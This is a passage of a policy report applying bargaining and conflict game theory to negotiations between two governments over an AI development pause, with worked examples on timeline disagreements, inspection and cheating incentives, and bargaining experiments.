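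Neither pattern should delay a deal in Yildiz's breakdown model, in which the chance of breakdown can vary over time. As long as the talks continue, arrival has not happened, so both sides can calculate today what A will believe on any future date of the talks. B therefore has no reason to expect better terms from waiting, because the terms signed today will already reflect A's future beliefs.

Evidence causes delay when neither side yet knows what it will show, as with test results or the effect of export controls on Chinese chipmaking. A expects such evidence to show AI accelerating, and B expects it to show the opposite. A needs the evidence more than B does, because months without a major AI advance gradually strengthen B's case, while the event that would prove A right comes too late to affect the talks.

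### Waiting for a date

Sometimes the parties know when their disagreement will end. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz 2014), two people negotiate over how to split a dollar before a fixed deadline. Each expects to have three-quarters of the bargaining power on the last day, when that power will determine the split. If a dollar at the deadline is worth more than two-thirds of a dollar now, each values waiting at more than half a dollar. No split today can give both of them that much, so they wait until the deadline to settle.

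The same delay happens without a deadline, before any date after which bargaining power will stay fixed for a long time, such as an election. Expecting the other side to hold out later no longer lowers anyone's hopes, because after that date neither side will have a shift in bargaining power to hold out for. With optimism of 0.5, waiting can use up as much as a third of the deal's value, and with the maximum optimism of 1, as much as half.

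Simsek and Yildiz extend a finding by the political scientist David Mayhew, who counted important laws passed by the US Congress between 1947 and 1990. Congresses in the two years before a presidential election passed 25 per cent fewer than those in the two years after. This fits their model, but legislators have other reasons to avoid compromise before an election, so it is weak evidence that optimism causes the delay. The wider evidence is mixed. The 2010 survey cites experiments in which even experienced negotiators overrate their prospects, but also a study by Henry Farber and Max Bazerman, who argued that optimism cannot explain why some forms of arbitration produce more settlements than others.

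### The capability review

An AI negotiation could easily create such a date. Suppose the two governments agree that independent evaluators will test both countries' leading models and announce who leads. Each expects the result to entitle it to three-quarters of the value of a deal. Assume for now that arrival before the review would leave both with nothing, so each side applies its effective discount rate, 36.3 per cent for A and 9.7 per cent for B. The figures below are this report's own calculations, based on Simsek and Yildiz's reasoning. Their paper gives both sides the same rate.

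| Time until the review | Value of waiting to A | Value of waiting to B | Total | Deal possible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.34 | No |
| 1 year | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.20 | No |
| 2 years | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 3 years | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 | Yes |

If the review is a year away, no division satisfies both sides. If it is two years away, a deal is possible, but A gets only 36 to 38 per cent, about half of what it expects from the review. A accepts because it thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that arrival will come before the review.

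The total passes 1 when the review is about 23 months away. If the governments schedule it two years ahead, they have roughly five weeks to sign. After that, both prefer to wait for the review, and the talks stall for almost two years. Negotiators who announce a review to build confidence could therefore delay the deal.

The width of this window depends on beliefs about timelines. If both governments expected arrival in three years, a deal would be possible whenever the review was more than 13 months away. If both expected it in fifteen years, the review would have to be more than four years away, because they would lose less by waiting.

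The result changes if the parties expect arrival to bring them something. In one of the previous section's cases, A expected 0.7 from arrival and B expected 0.4. With those expectations, waiting two years for the review is worth 0.69 to A and 0.67 to B, and a deal before the review is possible only if the review is at least about 18 years away. No one would schedule a review that far off, so in practice a government that expects to win will not sign before the review.

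The example also assumes that the review would settle the matter. A test of current models may not, because the next release could reverse the ranking, and different tests can give conflicting results, as they did for Kimi K3. The parties have less reason to wait for a result that might not last. Similarly, Simsek and Yildiz find that an uncertain or soft deadline causes a shorter delay than a firm one.

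The simplest remedy is to hold the review soon. Both sides would still wait for it, but for weeks instead of years. They could also sign a deal before the review, with trigger clauses that set the terms according to its result.

### When beliefs are hidden

So far each side has known what the other believes. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, traces failed bargains between rational states partly to the opposite situation. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and they have an incentive to misrepresent it. (His other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that both prefer.)

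A government can easily misstate its beliefs about timelines, and one that fears the arrival of advanced AI gains by appearing to expect it later. If A could pass off a three-year forecast as a fifteen-year one, its share would rise from 21 to 50 per cent. B should ignore such a claim, since A would make it whether or not it were true.

A could prove its patience by holding out, but B could safely believe it only after a stalemate of about two years and five months. If A expected arrival in three years, it would rather take 21 per cent now than wait that long for 50 per cent, whereas if it expected arrival in fifteen years, it would rather wait. By the end of that stalemate, according to the three-year forecast, arrival would more likely than not have happened.

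Offering a pause is risky for the same reason. B may conclude that A fears losing control of its systems, or that A's lead is smaller than it looks. On the previous section's figures, A's share could fall from 66 per cent to 30 if the offer convinces B that A fears catastrophe rather than expects to win. A government that wants a pause may therefore wait for someone else to propose it. A mediator's proposal would reveal less about what that government believes.

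Players also benefit from a reputation for confidence. Yildiz notes that the more optimistic a player is known to be, the larger its share, and that firm beliefs discourage the other side from trying to change them. He expects that players would pose as firm optimists if their beliefs were hidden. Public statements about timelines during a negotiation are therefore poor evidence of what a government thinks.

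### Can mutual optimism cause a conflict?

Political scientists disagree about whether rational states can fight because both expect to win. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational states cannot, and illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they can then pay a small fee to bet on who rolled higher.

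A naive player would bet on a 4 or more, but if Bob does this, Alice cannot win with a 4, so she should drop out with a 4, and so should Bob. Now a 5 can at best tie, so both drop out with a 5 too. That leaves only 6 against 6, a certain tie with a fee to pay, so nobody ever bets.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that if two states are both ready for war, each should infer from the other's willingness to fight that it has overrated itself or underrated its rival, and they should settle. Their proof covers many forms of negotiation and still holds if leaders ignore bad news. But it requires a common prior, or something close to one, and they accept that sufficiently different priors can lead to war.

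It also requires that either side can stop a war by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their example, war is worth a quarter to each side, and the settlement gives the first state four-fifths and the second one-fifth. The second state therefore prefers war, but the first can prevent it by choosing to negotiate.

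Slantchev and Tarar's model resembles Powell's: one state makes a single final offer, which the other accepts or answers with force. Suppose the second state wins a war with probability 3/4 if it is strong and 1/4 if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1 of the value in dispute. Offering 0.65 of that value always secures peace, while offering 0.15 satisfies only a weak opponent. The first state does better with the low offer unless it is more than 71 per cent sure that its opponent is strong. War therefore follows when the first state is optimistic and the second is strong. Fey and Ramsay reply that the first state learns its mistake from the refusal and would then want to make a better offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if it could always make another offer before the fighting started, it would never need to concede anything.

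Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, show that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defends mutual optimism as a rational cause of war, arguing that an enemy's motives are hard to infer.

Slantchev and Tarar's assumption fits AI restraint better than Fey and Ramsay's assumption that states can impose peace. Neither government can impose a pause, because either can start a race alone. A government that underrates its rival may offer too little, and the race continues.

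As with the dice, a refusal should still change the other side's beliefs when the disagreement comes from secrets. If Beijing refuses a pause that Washington thought generous, Beijing may know something about its unreleased models that Washington doesn't, so Washington should become less sure of its lead. If the two governments have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently, the refusal gives Washington no reason to change its mind, because it already knew that Beijing disagreed.

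## Models of whether an AI pause would hold

In Yildiz's models, a deal is permanent. But no court can enforce an AI pause, and either government may be much stronger in two years. Before signing, each side has to consider whether the other will want to keep complying.

### Promises that a stronger rival could break

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes this commitment problem. A side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms, so the side that expects to weaken may fight or, in the case of AI, race while it still has the advantage.

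Suppose a pause is worth 1 in total, spread evenly over the years, and each year's benefits count for 10 per cent less than the previous year's. Government A leads and could secure 0.7 by racing now. B would get 0.2, and the race would destroy the remaining 0.1. Both would prefer a pause that permanently gave A 0.75 and B 0.25. But if B caught up during the first year of the pause, A could secure only 0.4 by racing after that, so B would then offer A no more than 0.4. The most B can offer A today is all of the first year's benefits, worth 0.1, plus that later share, worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 today. The total of 0.46 is less than the 0.7 A could secure by racing now, so A races.

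A would sign only if it expected that it could secure at least 0.67 a year later, so even a small, quick loss of strength is enough to prevent a deal. In a 2006 article, Robert Powell traced several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power of this kind.

### When only one side expects the shift

In the example, A refuses because of what A believes. If A expects B to catch up and B does not, B can sincerely offer to keep today's terms for ever and A will still say no. B may conclude that A wants to dominate it. If only B expects to catch up, A signs without worrying, and the trouble starts later, when B asks for better terms. (Fearon does not treat these cases, and the reasoning about them is original here.)

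When only A is worried, the disagreement can help the two sides reach a deal, because B expects a guarantee to cost it almost nothing. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will catch up, and B thinks the chance is 5 per cent. If B promises to pay A 0.3 in that event, the promise is worth 0.18 to A and costs B 0.015 by B's estimate. But B would be strong enough to refuse by the time the payment fell due, so it would have to hand over collateral in advance, such as chips held in a third country. Tan proposes a similar arrangement for developers, who would put money in escrow before deploying a system and forfeit it if they deployed without a safety certificate.

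Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a shift in power whose date nobody knows. One state works on a nuclear weapon while a rival gets imperfect information about its progress. Without a deal, the rival watches and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the rival finds out, so the bomb sometimes comes as a surprise, and the rival sometimes goes to war by mistake. In their appendix, they prove that once the bomb exists the two states settle on new terms and never fight, so the danger of war is limited to the period before it.

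A government that expects advanced AI soon would see an imminent breakthrough in evidence that a government with longer timelines would dismiss. During a pause, the first government would be more likely to withdraw over a false alarm, and the second would be more likely to miss a real breach.

*Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) models when a deal can stop a nuclear weapons programme. In the model, a deal is possible only if the alternative is a costly conflict, and is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, although the threat behind it is also harsher (immediate conflict instead of sanctions). A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one.

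If a state and its rival disagree about how advanced the state's nuclear programme is, the result depends on which of them thinks it is further along. A rival that believes the bomb is near will offer terms suited to an advanced programme, which a state that thinks its programme is rudimentary should be glad to take. If instead the state thinks it is about to succeed and the rival thinks the programme is at an early stage, the state will reject the rival's offer. A laggard in AI that privately expects a breakthrough would likewise find every offer too low.

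Spaniel (2019) examines whether concessions can stop a state from building nuclear weapons in the long run. If preventive war is a credible threat, or if the bomb is very expensive, the rising state does not build one even without concessions. Otherwise, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts. The deal lasts because the rising state would build if the concessions stopped. This gives the leader in AI a reason to keep making concessions, but the two governments have to agree roughly on what the laggard's programme is worth. A leader that expects advanced AI in fifteen years may offer far too little to a laggard that expects it in three.

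Better information does not always help. Improved intelligence, sabotage or missile defence may discourage one potential nuclear proliferator but encourage another, according to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the 2016 paper.

### Patience makes a deal easier to keep and harder to reach

A state that cares more about the future has more to lose from breaking an agreement, so political scientists used to conclude that such states cooperate more easily. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for a long time.

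His model has two phases. In the first, two states must choose between two possible deals, one better for each of them, and both pay a cost until one gives in. In the second, they carry out the deal, and each can gain for a while by secretly cheating. The other side notices only after a detection lag, and from then on neither cooperates again. If the discount rate is r, the lag is Δ, cheating brings a per year, the deal brings z per year and non-cooperation costs c per year, a state keeps the deal when

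r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

The expected wait for a deal is (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]), where x and y are the first state's yearly shares under its better and worse deals, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs, and r is the discount rate. More patient states have a lower discount rate, so they wait longer.

Suppose two governments are choosing between a 60–40 and a 40–60 split, cheating brings 1.5 a year and non-cooperation costs each side 0.1. If both expect arrival in three years and so discount at 36.3 per cent, they take about seven months to agree, but the one with the smaller share will cheat unless the other can detect it within about twelve months. If both expect arrival in fifteen years and discount at 9.7 per cent, they take about two years to agree, but the deal survives a detection lag of almost four years. Inspection therefore matters most when governments expect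 arrival soon. The example assumes that arrival leaves both with nothing and that cheating does not bring it closer, which makes a pause look easier to sustain.

Fearon gives both states the same discount rate. If the rates differ, his reasoning implies that, in the equilibrium where both hold out for a while, the long-timeline government gives in first about 79 per cent of the time. The short-timeline government loses so much by waiting that it would hold out only if it thought its rival was about to give in. I would not put much weight on this result, because the game has other equilibria, including one in which the short-timeline government concedes at once. It does show that impatience can fail to produce a concession when only two versions of the terms are available.

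Fearon also concludes that if neither side expects to be able to enforce any deal, bargaining hard is pointless, and a state may as well sign a deal it doesn't intend to observe. Quick agreement on an AI pause without inspections might therefore be a sign that some signatories don't intend to observe it.

### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan works out how long a pause between two AI powers could last. The paper starts from the response window, the time a country has to answer a rival's secret breach before the breach becomes decisive.

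In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. Initially, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from picking up what the leader has already learned, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. If both countries pause and the follower later breaches the deal, the leader therefore has twelve months to notice and restart.

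In Gan's model, both sides keep adding chips during the pause and computing capacity doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower could catch up in 8.61 months if it cheated a year into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it cheated after two years. The visible gap between the two sides stays the same throughout. Gan contrasts this with the power shifts Powell described in 2006, because here the change is in the capacity to break out, which is hidden.

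Whether a country cheats depends on four payoffs. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the technology another 4, which the countries expect to share equally unless one advances while the other pauses. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | Calculation |
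| --- | --- | --- |
| It advances secretly and its rival never answers | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Without inspection, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, and both end up with a payoff of 1.0. Inspection changes this because a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own AI development, which leaves the cheater with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

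Suppose inspectors would detect a breach at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window is w months. The chance that they detect it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The expected value of cheating is then 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), which is no higher than the 2.5 from complying when m × w is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a twelve-month window, this deterrence condition requires at least 0.0319 detections a month.

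The participation condition limits how much inspection the countries will accept. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.0556. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the inspection needed to deter a breach would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

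Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause supportable through month 31.8 of the proposed 36. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a breach could succeed, so the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost makes the pause unsupportable from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the pause is supportable only through month 10.9, down from 18.9. If both sides commit to equal amounts of safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and is supportable through month 25.5.

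Some beliefs about AI progress affect these dates much more than others. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last supportable date is month 10.9. But if the advance from automated coding to AI that beats top experts takes 36 months instead of 18, the date moves only slightly, to month 19.1, because Gan still assumes that the follower needs twelve months to catch up. Two governments could therefore disagree about how long that advance will take and still agree about how long a pause would last. Disagreement about chip growth or the follower's own research would be a bigger obstacle to agreement. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and Gan finds that in that case no pause is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

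In Gan's model, a pause lasts longer when both governments are optimistic about their shares of control. Gan assumes that the shares add up to one. If each government instead expects 55 per cent, and Gan's other figures stay the same, the critical window falls to about five months. If each expects only 45 per cent, the window rises to 8.94 months and the pause ends at month 10.8. Optimism has this effect because Gan assumes that a pause preserves each side's share, so a confident government has more to protect and less to gain from cheating. A government that thinks the pause would erode its lead, as A did at the start of this section, would not reason this way.

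The dates depend on payoffs that Gan presents as illustrations, not estimates. The model also counts a breach as decisive once the follower passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but if the leader waits out the 36 months and restarts, the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. If only reaching the final stage first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat. Gan also solves each review date separately. If both sides knew exactly when the pause would stop being worth keeping, each might want to leave just before the other, and then earlier still, but Gan does not work out whether that would happen.

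### What each side believes about the window

In Gan's model, both countries have the same view of the response window. The calculations in this subsection are original to this report and cover the case where their views differ.

Suppose the governments set monitoring at 0.0319 findings a month because A, the leader, thinks the follower, B, would need twelve months to catch up. A therefore puts the probability that inspectors uncover a breach in time at 32 per cent, which is just enough to deter B. But if B thinks it could catch up in 5.74 months, it puts that probability at 17 per cent. Cheating is then worth about 2.83 to B and complying is worth 2.5, so B cheats. At this level of monitoring, A's estimate of the catch-up time doesn't affect B's choice.

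With the beliefs reversed, A fears a window of 5.74 months and B thinks it is twelve. B complies, but A may not sign. If A assumes that B shares its belief, it will ask for 0.0667 findings a month, which is more than either side will pay for.

A's alarm affects whether it signs mostly by changing how likely it thinks B is to cheat. Suppose monitoring is a little stronger, at 0.0375 findings a month, and A thinks its own secret programme would need twelve months to succeed. If A also thinks B's window is twelve months, it will sign and comply as long as it thinks the chance that B will cheat is below 28 per cent. If it thinks B's window is 5.74 months, the limit is 23 per cent. A's view of the window therefore has only a small effect on the risk it will accept.

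A short-timeline government's most obvious argument for stricter inspection, that a secret programme could succeed within six months, would make cheating more attractive to a rival that believed it. A might do better to ask for stricter inspection on other grounds, or to propose chip limits that would lengthen the time a secret programme needs without revealing how short A thinks that time is.

### Whether fear of catastrophe holds rivals back

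In Gan's model, catastrophe is less likely when fewer countries race. Other models make different assumptions and reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether a shared danger restrains anyone.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The model assumes that one of the two will build human-level AI first. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. If either country accelerates, both also lose a fixed amount because of the danger.

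If that cost is 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates no matter what its rival does and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the cost is 3, each country holds back if it expects the other to, and accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate. The countries then need only convince each other that they will hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with some commercial return in each round before arrival. They say that a low chance of arrival per round makes cooperation easier, but by their formula this is true only when the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost. With a cost of 2, restraint has to bring in at least 0.2 a year more than accelerating if both countries expect arrival in three years, but only about 0.03 more if they expect it in fifteen. With a cost of 3, the relation reverses. Restraint holds even if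 accelerating brings in almost 0.3 a year more when both countries expect arrival in three years, but it fails above about 0.04 when they expect it in fifteen. Countries that fear the race are therefore more tempted by commercial gains if they think arrival is far off.

Tan's model leaves no such room for restraint, because a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser alike and so the harm cancels out. Suppose deployment costs 1, the chance that the AI is safe is 80 per cent, the loser of the race gets nothing and a catastrophe would cost each side 20. Each rival deploys once the prize is worth 1.25, although deploying is worthwhile in itself only when the prize exceeds 6.25. If a catastrophe would cost each side 100, deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 26.25, but the rivals still deploy at 1.25. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

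The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues conflicts with Tan's less than it seems to. In the RAND model, a country whose rival is already accelerating faces the danger whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's model. Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own describes a race already under way. Whether a government thinks the race has begun may depend on its timeline. If it expects advanced AI in three years, it may think its rival is already racing, while a government that expects it in fifteen may think that neither side has really started.

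Roussel and colleagues find more room for restraint because, in their model, only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe. A country that pauses therefore makes the world safer in the cases where it still wins. Suppose the rivals are level, the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. By their formulas, each government will then pause if its rival does, provided it thinks losing control would be at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it thinks losing control would be more than 2.17 times as bad, it will pause even if its rival races. They call the range between these two values the "Trust" world, because the outcome there depends on each side's confidence in the other.

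If one country is ahead, with a 73 per cent chance of winning when both choose the same policy, the two countries have different thresholds for pausing. The leader pauses on its own above 0.70, but the laggard joins in only above 1.57. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

| Model | What determines the danger | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races |
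| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abraham and colleagues | Whether anyone accelerates | Hold back if the shared cost exceeds the gain from racing | Race |
| Tan | How safe AI is when someone deploys it | Not covered, since the race is under way | Race |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether the winner raced | Pause above a moderate level of fear | Pause above a higher level of fear |
| Gan | How many countries race | Pause if inspection is strong enough | Race, unless the danger is extreme |

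The models differ on whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer while its rival races. Roussel and colleagues seem right that it does if the restrained country might still win. Tan assumes it doesn't, which fits better if the rival is about to deploy.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks and benefits alike, and leave differing perceptions for later work. By their reasoning, one unworried country is enough to prevent restraint. If one country estimates the shared cost at 2 and the other at 3, the first accelerates whatever the other does, and the second accelerates because it expects this.

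Roussel and colleagues also leave differing beliefs to later work, but their thresholds suggest a more lopsided outcome. If two evenly matched rivals rate the harm from losing control at 2.5 and 0.5, the first pauses alone, and the second races and wins about two times in three. If the first rated the harm at 1.5, it would race too. One side's fear can therefore produce a unilateral concession, but only if that fear is strong.

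Tan models a difference in beliefs about safety rather than timelines. A government that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. In the example above, suppose each government puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75. The prize at which it deploys then falls from 1.25 to zero. This small difference matters more to a government that fears catastrophe more, so the most fearful government may be in the greatest hurry to deploy. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 44 per cent of it would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

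Fear of catastrophe can also undermine a pause by weakening the threat to restart. In Gan's model, a pause holds only if a country that discovers a breach would rather restart than wait, and with the baseline figures it would. But if it believed that a two-sided race would end in catastrophe more than about 53 per cent of the time, it would rather let its rival go ahead, and a rival that knew this would cheat. When Gan uses the risks of the underlying scenario, in which racing ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, a pause can hold only between month 6.1, when safety research has made the threat to restart believable, and month 10.4. A government that fears the arrival of advanced AI therefore has to persuade its rival that it would race again if the rival cheated.

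### Signals of restraint

In the Trust world and in the milder version of the RAND model, both governments would accept a pause if each could be sure the other would keep to it. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for a country to show credibly that it is holding back. Such a signal is credible only if a government that planned to cheat would not send it.

Agreeing to inspections may fail this test. Suppose monitoring is as strong as the countries in Gan's model would accept, at 0.0556 findings a month. An honest government gets a payoff of 1.0 after subtracting the burden of monitoring, no more than it would get by racing. A government that thinks it could catch up secretly in 5.74 months expects 1.10 from signing and cheating, so it is at least as eager to sign. On these figures, a rival's consent to inspections is weak evidence about its plans.

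A government can make its commitment to a pause more convincing by giving up the means of cheating. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks because both sides keep adding chips, so a government that stopped adding them would have much less to gain from a later breach. A unilateral halt could also be a signal. In Gan's example, the leader could stop for up to twelve months before the follower overtook it.

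Governments that disagree about AI timelines can easily misread each other's signals of commitment to a pause. A six-month halt uses up much of the time a short-timeline government thinks is left before advanced AI, but a long-timeline rival may not see it as a sacrifice. If the long-timeline government refuses a freeze on new chips because it would lose business, the short-timeline government may take the refusal as evidence that its rival plans to cheat.

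According to Tan, if monitoring confirms that a rival is years away from being able to deploy, the leader can slow down and work on safety. If it shows that the rival is nearly ready, the side that is behind may deploy an unsafe system early to avoid losing. Openness about progress is therefore most reassuring while both governments still think advanced AI is far away, which is also when the long-timeline government sees the least need for openness.

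## Bargaining experiments and simulation games

The models in the last three sections assume that negotiators work out how much each side loses from delay and set their demands accordingly. Since the 1980s, economists have tested this assumption by paying students to bargain with each other. The students respond to the incentives, but much less than the models predict, and many propose an equal split.

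### How much impatient players concede

In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth published an experiment in which pairs of people bargained over a sum that lost value each time they failed to agree, faster for some players than for others. Researchers in Oslo and Copenhagen later repeated three versions of it with 150 students.

In the two-round versions, the responder can reject the first offer and claim everything in the second round. If a dollar in the second round is worth 40 cents to the responder, the proposer should offer 40 per cent at the start, or 60 per cent if it is worth 60 cents. A third round lets the first proposer make the final offer, and the predicted opening offer drops to 16 per cent.

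| Version | Predicted first offer | Average first offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rounds, impatient responder | 40% | 42% |
| Two rounds, more patient responder | 60% | 45% |
| Three rounds, impatient responder | 16% | 43% |

The more patient responders were offered about 3 points more instead of 20, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether even that gap was more than chance. The third round had no detectable effect.

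*Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) used real delays in payment instead of shrinking the money to represent waiting. In the experiment, 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, each played ten games over how to divide $50, with one game paid out at random. Each pair bargained in a single sitting, but every rejected offer postponed payment by a week for some players and a month for others. Players knew each other's delays. After each rejection, there was also a 25 per cent chance that the game would end with nothing for either side.

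When they went first, players who faced weekly delays asked for 54.1 per cent on average, and those who faced monthly delays asked for 52.1 per cent. The gap grew to about 3 percentage points in the last five games. Kim and colleagues conclude that patience is a real source of bargaining power, though a small one, since about half of all opening proposals were equal splits.

Kim and colleagues could not say exactly what Rubinstein's model predicts here, because they did not know how impatient each student was. If a student values money 2 per cent less when it comes a week later and 8 per cent less when it comes a month later, the model predicts, with the risk of termination included, that the weekly player will ask for 63 per cent and the monthly player for 54. That is a gap of 9 points, but the gap in the experiment was 2.

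The advantage also depended on immediate payment. When Kim and colleagues delayed every payment by another week, both groups asked for 53.2 per cent. The players seem to have exploited each other's eagerness to be paid that day more than their general dislike of waiting. The benefits of an AI pause would arrive over years, so this kind of impatience may matter little in the talks. It could matter more if a leader wants a signing ceremony before an election.

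None of these experiments covers two parties who expect an outside event at different dates. Kim and colleagues note that a risk of breakdown imposes the same cost on both players, because the game ends for both at once. Everyone in their experiment also knew that the risk was 25 per cent. Testing the missing case would require players who believed in different risks and bargained knowing that they disagreed.

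Habit also affects the terms people agree to. In *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) discuss an experiment they ran with C. Tomlinson, in which every unit that player II gave up was worth two to player I. In theory, player I should get 8 and player II 2 if player I is more patient, and each should get 4 if player II is more patient. Each student first played eight practice games against a computer programmed to steer them towards one of these outcomes, then played 16 games against other people.

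Students who had practised the 8–2 split moved steadily to 4–4 when theory favoured it, but those who had practised 4–4 barely moved towards 8–2 when theory favoured that split. Binmore and Swierzbinski suggest that some players start attached to a split they regard as fair and give it up slowly or never. The published account, *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, concludes that learning, rationality and fairness all affect the outcome.

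In Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), players earned their disagreement payoffs (what each would get if they reached no deal) instead of having them assigned. About a quarter of the time, one player could get more than half of the total by walking away, and so had no reason to accept an equal split. Even so, players made less use of their bargaining position than theory predicts.

These results suggest that the earlier formula exaggerates the effect of timelines on the terms of a deal. It gave a short-timeline government 21 per cent when arrival would ruin both sides. If governments bargained like these students, that government's share would be much closer to half. Governments have more at stake and better advisers, which might bring them nearer to the theory, but they also have publics who would notice an unequal deal. Governments may also disagree about whether equality means the same compute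 cap for both or the same percentage cut, which would preserve the American lead.

### Bargaining against the clock

Simsek and Yildiz's theory predicts that overconfident parties will wait for a deadline before settling. Yildiz cites a 1988 study by Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker as laboratory evidence that agreements bunch just before a deadline. The bunching varied less with the details of the game than other outcomes did. The bunching doesn't show that overconfidence causes the delay, since players may wait because they hope the other side will give in first.

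A tight deadline can prevent agreement. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students played department heads who had to divide a salary budget. A quiz determined the higher performer in each pair, and the instructions said that higher performers had received two-thirds in the past. One student could therefore appeal to precedent and the other to equality. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. With ten minutes to bargain, 4.5 per cent of pairs failed to agree. With 90 seconds, 31.4 per cent failed, and with 45 seconds, 38.1 per cent.

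Most pairs still had time for several offers, so typing speed alone doesn't explain the failures. Time pressure hurt pairs most when their first proposals were far apart. Other experiments have found that time pressure makes people concede faster, so its effect probably depends on how much the parties disagree at the start.

This complicates the earlier advice to hold a capability review soon. An early date wastes less time, but governments that start far apart may need some of that time to move towards each other. The comparison is loose, because every pair in these experiments could see the same clock, whereas in AI talks the short-timeline government may think much less time remains than its rival does.

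### Different forecasts from the same facts

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that give reason to doubt that governments would agree more if they studied the same evidence. The experimenters randomly made each student the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and gave both sides the same case file. The students predicted what a judge would award and then tried to settle.

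Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, and the pairs whose predictions differed most were the least likely to settle. When students learned their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people weigh evidence selectively once they know which side they are on. They also report that correcting the bias, for example by asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case, could reduce impasses. Outside the laboratory, they found a similar bias in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

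In AI negotiations, both governments already know which of them is ahead. The leader has reason to hope that advanced AI will arrive early, before its rival catches up, and the laggard has reason to hope that it will arrive late. If these hopes bias their forecasts, timeline beliefs may partly reflect who is ahead, and joint briefings on AI progress would narrow their disagreement less than the organisers expect. Governments would do better to agree on how they will interpret a test before anyone knows the results.

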